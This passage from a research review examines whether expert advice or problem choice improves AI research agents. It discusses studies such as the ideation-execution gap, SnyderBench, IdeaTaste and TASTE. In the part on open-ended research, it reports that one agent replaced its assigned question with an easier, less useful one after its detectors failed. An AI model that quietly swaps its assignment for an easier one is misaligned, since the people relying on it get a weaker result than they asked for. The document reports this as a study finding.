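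Sonnet 3.5's ideas were worth about 10% more than Qwen3-8B's with the stronger coder and 11% more with the weaker one. The V × q model predicts equal percentages if each coder is equally likely to implement either planner's ideas. With three runs per contest, the close match could be a coincidence.

Sonnet 3.5 gained 7.9 points from advice that came from another copy of itself, so the benefit did not require a more knowledgeable adviser. Part of it may have come simply from being told to continue. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 22 easier contests by replacing the idea agent with a fixed reply:

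| Reply to a request for help | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, because the agent cannot ask | 69.7 |
| "I have no suggestions", and use your own judgement | 68.7 |
| Keep improving your solution | 75.0 |
| An idea from Sonnet 3.5 | 80.1 |

The encouragement accounts for about half of the average gain, 5.3 of 10.4 points, though the researchers describe its effect as small. The early models often stopped at their first working solution, and any reply that kept them working would have helped. When the researchers count only the best of three runs, encouragement accounts for about a third of the gain and specific ideas account for the rest.

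Like the pseudocode hints for the speedrun, the ideas also included some of the coding. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, Sonnet 3.5's agent had found that the numbers in its data, such as votes and comments, were of little use. The reply gave formulas for combining them, for instance dividing a user's net votes by total votes, and a formula like this is most of the code needed to carry out the idea. The coding agent's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.64.

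Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to give better advice. They collected 1,000 moments from ten other contests when an agent had asked for help. For each one, Qwen3-8B proposed eight ideas, and a coding agent that stayed fixed during training tried to implement each idea in a single step. Qwen3-8B received a reward for each idea that improved the solution. After training, its advice was about as good as Sonnet 3.5's on average, and better on the best of three runs (63.1 compared with 60.9).

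Training shifted the advice towards the data and away from the model. Suggestions for new features, meaning quantities calculated from the raw data, rose from 13.4% to 20.9% of its ideas. These improved the solution 64.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for suggestions about tuning settings. They may be better ideas or just easier to build in one step. The reward is the same in either case, as it was for Qwen3-30B. The trained model's advice also helped when Qwen3-8B wrote the code, so its usefulness was not limited to one strong coder.

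These gains apply to contests where coding was already manageable. Zhang and colleagues left out the 15 hardest contests because agents often failed to submit a valid entry in time. Good advice might have made less difference in those.

### When people carry out the plans

A coding agent's limits matter less if skilled people carry out the plans instead. In an earlier study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random from those on their preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. The researchers did not know which kind they had. They had three months to carry out the idea without changing its central method, and spent 103 hours on average. Each then wrote a short paper, which four or five experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

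Each project had a different coder, so the study relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. This seems to have worked. Reviewers rated code quality at 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. They rated how closely the projects followed the original ideas at 6.5 out of 10 for the experts' ideas and 6.4 for the model's.

Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas as written proposals. The table compares those scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the scores of the finished projects.

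| | Experts' ideas, on paper | Experts' ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on every measure before people carried them out, but lower afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than the experts' scores on all four measures. The difference between the two groups after the projects were carried out is less certain. It is significant on most measures if every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. With one average score per project, none of the differences is significant.

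Si and colleagues found little evidence that the people carrying out the ideas had made them worse. In both groups, these people made about three changes per project, all to experimental details such as the datasets, models or metrics. The model often proposed expensive studies with native speakers or other experts, and in six projects people replaced these with automatic scoring. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

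The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation: those who saw only the idea often assumed that the method would work, while those who saw the finished project could check whether it beat simple alternatives, how much computing it used and whether the comparisons were fair. Most of the scores ideas received on paper were only weakly related to the scores they received once carried out.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans were therefore no better than the experts', and probably worse, even when skilled people did the coding. Better programming alone would not have made that model a strong researcher. The experts' ideas averaged only 4.0 overall, so an expert's plan can be mediocre. Because scores before and after implementation were weakly related, researchers running hint experiments also cannot confirm a plan's quality by asking other experts to read it.

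The study has limits besides its age. All the ideas were about prompting language models, which people could test without training a large model. Another 23 people started a project but did not finish it, nearly all for personal reasons, and the researchers dropped one idea because it was too vague to carry out.

A more recent comparison suggests that models still struggle with specific methods. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six current models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but were far behind in concrete approaches. This seems to conflict with the results for Opus 5.5, but the models in *IdeaTaste* had to commit to a method on paper, whereas Opus 5.5 could try about 24 experiments and learn from each one. Resemblance to published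 work is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a good method may not have been published that year.

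## What these tests leave out: choosing the problem

In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose the problem and how to score it before the agent started, so a hint could change only the method. For instance, ideas from 28 researchers did not raise the scores of Anthropic's agents at fixing faults such as sycophancy. This is some evidence that the agents needed little help finding a remedy for sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory should work on that problem, because the teams with and without an idea had the same assignment.

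Choosing a problem also means deciding what would count as solving it. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, a commentary on the same Anthropic study, describes a run in which agents had only one test to guide their work on prompt injection. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. In the main runs, which used several tests per fault, the winning methods also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had not seen. People had made the planning decision to use several tests. In a variant of TasteVal that hid the scoring rule, Claude Opus 5.0 became about half as efficient.

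Wen and colleagues think that vaguer, riskier problems need human judgement most, so they want to give agents the well-specified ones and leave researchers more time for the rest. Hint experiments have not tested whether the vaguer problems need people. Several evaluations from the second half of 2026 come closer to testing this, although none is a hint experiment.

### Good designs for weaker questions

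*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. In its test, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote 15 proposals for studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important causal question with a design that could answer it. The models received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work.

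The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics. They compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question, and which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics if nobody knew the answers yet.

GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time. Early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effects from whatever led those states to adopt it. Since January 2026, almost all new frontier models have beaten Snyder more than half the time. These models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is exposed to a policy. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews,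 gives GPT-6.2 Astra a win rate of 93%.

The models did much worse on the value of their questions. According to 杨, no OpenAI model won more than half of these comparisons, and only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models. Winning half is a high bar, though, because the comparisons match a model's typical draft against some of the best-known papers of a long career.

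SnyderBench separates questions from designs only partly. The score for the question also depends on the design, because a poorly designed study teaches little. The score for the design depends on the question too, because a narrow question is often easier to answer convincingly. A model that starts from a clean natural experiment and asks whatever question the experiment can answer would score high on design and low on the question because of that one choice. To separate the two, the researchers could give the models Snyder's questions and ask only for designs, then have a person design studies for the models' questions.

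The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether quality means much here, and whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. That preference could not have had much effect in their own test unless the graders guessed who had written each question. The scores also don't look like pure guesswork, which would have put some OpenAI models above 50% and others below. The graders probably shared some preference, though it may have come mainly from the language models among them.

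Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, describes a much larger study that found a similar pattern. Over twelve weeks, AI agents produced 936 studies in 35 laboratories run by people. Raters who did not know the source scored the agents' studies higher than recent human preprints for rigour but lower for novelty and significance.

### Matching what researchers published next

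*IdeaTaste*, which compared models' proposals with papers from 2026, seems to suggest the opposite, since its models came closer to people on broad directions than on concrete approaches. In each of four areas, such as code generation, one language model split every proposal and paper into parts, including the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judged which parts matched.

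Two researchers in the same field rarely have exactly the same idea, so the 2026 papers are also compared with one another to set a human baseline. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

The next table gives the share of 2026 papers with a match on each part, averaged over the four areas. These agents each received a topic but chose their own problem within it.

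| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 13.7% | 3.1% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The table only partly supports the researchers' conclusion about concrete approaches. Llama 4 Scout reached about 30% of the human level on both problems and approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did somewhat worse on approaches than on problems, but it was already below 10% of the human level on problems. The claim that agents find the right directions rests mostly on broad labels for tasks and methods, and an agent can work on the same task as a community without addressing any of the same questions.

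The conflict with SnyderBench is therefore smaller than it looks. The tests also measure different things, since a design can be convincing without being the one people chose. *IdeaTaste* mostly used small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, while SnyderBench included the strongest models.

Matching later papers may not be a sign of good judgement, because what a field publishes depends on fashion, funding and the computers people have, as well as on which problems matter. Even a proposal that matches a later paper perfectly describes a project that somebody was about to do anyway.

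Eleven reviewers checked this by rating 192 documents, half of them model-written proposals and half human papers from 2026, without knowing the source. Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched very few and got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Across these models, matching human ideas was a poor guide to quality.

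Comparing the proposals with each other gives it a little more support. Those with no human counterpart scored 46.6 for expected success, against 54.2 for those with one, and the researchers infer that the proposals without a counterpart were weak directions, not overlooked opportunities. But the two groups' overall ratings were nearly the same (37.9 and 39.2), and human papers without a counterpart did as well as those with one. Published papers also have an advantage on expected success, because projects that fail often go unpublished.

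Citations are another possible measure. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly other researchers cited them, then tests whether a model can reproduce the ranking from the papers' core ideas. Citation speed at least separates influential papers from forgotten ones, but it also tends to be higher for popular topics and well-known authors.

### How often experts agree

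The alternative is to ask experts directly, which works only if they agree to some extent. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to TasteVal, measured this agreement in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that pass a test fail in real use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

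Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement in general, and afterwards researchers from different pairs agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which such a researcher saw a difference of at least two points, and other researchers agreed with these judgements 77% of the time.

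A simple calculation shows what these figures could mean for a single expert. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each expert picks it with probability r, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

| Agreement between two experts | Chance that one expert picks the better proposal |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

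So an expert reading a proposal alone might choose correctly about five times in eight. A majority vote of five such experts would be right about 72% of the time.

All 135 proposals came from one model and had passed several rounds of filtering, so they were probably closer in quality than a typical mix, which makes it harder for experts to agree. But agreement was also low in an earlier Stanford study that mixed human and AI proposals. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports 56.1% agreement in that study, compared with 66% and 71.9% among reviewers of finished papers at two major conferences, so experts seem to agree more once they can see results.

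This matters for any experiment that describes its hint as "the expert plan". Experts' plans vary widely, and a colleague might well have advised against the one used. If that plan doesn't raise the score, the researcher has learned something about it but much less about expert advice in general. Using many experts, as Anthropic did, is an improvement, provided the results show how much the ideas differed and not only their average.

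Discussion or voting can remove some disagreements but not others. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to missing some earlier work. A careful second reading would fix many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which only an experiment can settle. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Neither researcher is mistaken in those cases, so the formula's assumption that one proposal is simply better does not hold.

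Models judged proposals less accurately than the researchers did. Claude Fable 5 picked the benchmark's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were close to chance. The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points. An agent with this habit may carry out an assignment well but fail to notice that the assignment is a poor one.

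Most of the 92 pairs compare proposals written for different questions, so they test judgement about problems. But the preferences come from overall scores, which reflect both the problem and the approach. The researchers also scored each separately, so it would be fairly easy to make a version that compares only the problems.

### A given question without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, kept the problem fixed but removed the score. The Princeton-led group gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about how language models' personas are organized and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising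 approaches.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and its own graphics processors. The authors then reviewed the two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was that the agents dropped good hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. The initial ideas and the engineering were smaller problems. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early approaches, and the agents ran hundreds of hours of experiments without serious trouble.

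The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted their drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A direction would probably have helped little here, since the agents started with ideas similar to the experts'. A solution sketch might have helped more by giving them a reason to persist after one weak result. Choosing the problem can also continue after work begins. When the detectors failed, the second agent replaced its question with an easier and less useful one, which a task with a fixed score would not have allowed.

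The evidence is limited to two papers, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without people. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report finding nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative results.

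Newer models may do better, but they have not solved the general problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts.

### A hint experiment about problems

None of these evaluations compares the same agent with and without a problem chosen by an expert. To test this, researchers could give one group of agents problems from a range of experts, let a second group choose their own problems in the same field, and give a third group problems picked at random from the "future work" sections of recent papers. Every agent would have the same model, scaffold and budget, and would pick its own method. If the random problems led to results as good as those of the other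 two groups, neither the experts nor the agents would have shown any skill in choosing.

The experts would have to choose without help from AI, and many of them no longer work that way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 scientists use ChatGPT. They found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask it what to investigate, although they usually supply the specific research question themselves.

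Judges who don't know where each problem came from would rate the results. Agents would write all the reports, so blinding is easier here than in *IdeaTaste*, whose reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written. The judges should rate the question before they see the answer, and then rate the answer separately, because a single overall rating could hide who chose the better problem. Suppose an expert's problem is worth 80 points and the agent solves it 20% of the time, while the agent's own problem is worth 40 and it solves that 60% of the time. The agent averages 16 points on the expert's problem and 24 on its own, although the expert chose the better problem.

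The main cost comes from the judges' disagreement. Suppose the project with the expert's problem really is better in 60% of pairs. The table shows roughly how many pairs the researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, assuming one judge per pair and the Princeton group's budget of $3,000 per project.

| Chance that a judge picks the better project | Pairs needed | Model usage |
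|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | $1.2 million |
| 80% | 550 | $3.3 million |
| 62% | 3,400 | $20 million |

These figures leave out graphics processors and the judges' pay. The agents might not spend their full budgets (the Princeton agents didn't), and using a panel of judges for each pair would reduce the number of projects. Kirgis and colleagues say that careful reviewing takes experts days per paper, which is why they studied only two.

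Measuring later outcomes, such as whether other researchers build on the results, would avoid some of the judges' disagreements. But those outcomes take a year or more to appear, and by then the models in the experiment would be long out of date. A quicker version could stop at the choice of problem, with experts rating the problems before any agent works on them. It would cost far less, but experts agree least when they judge ideas on paper.
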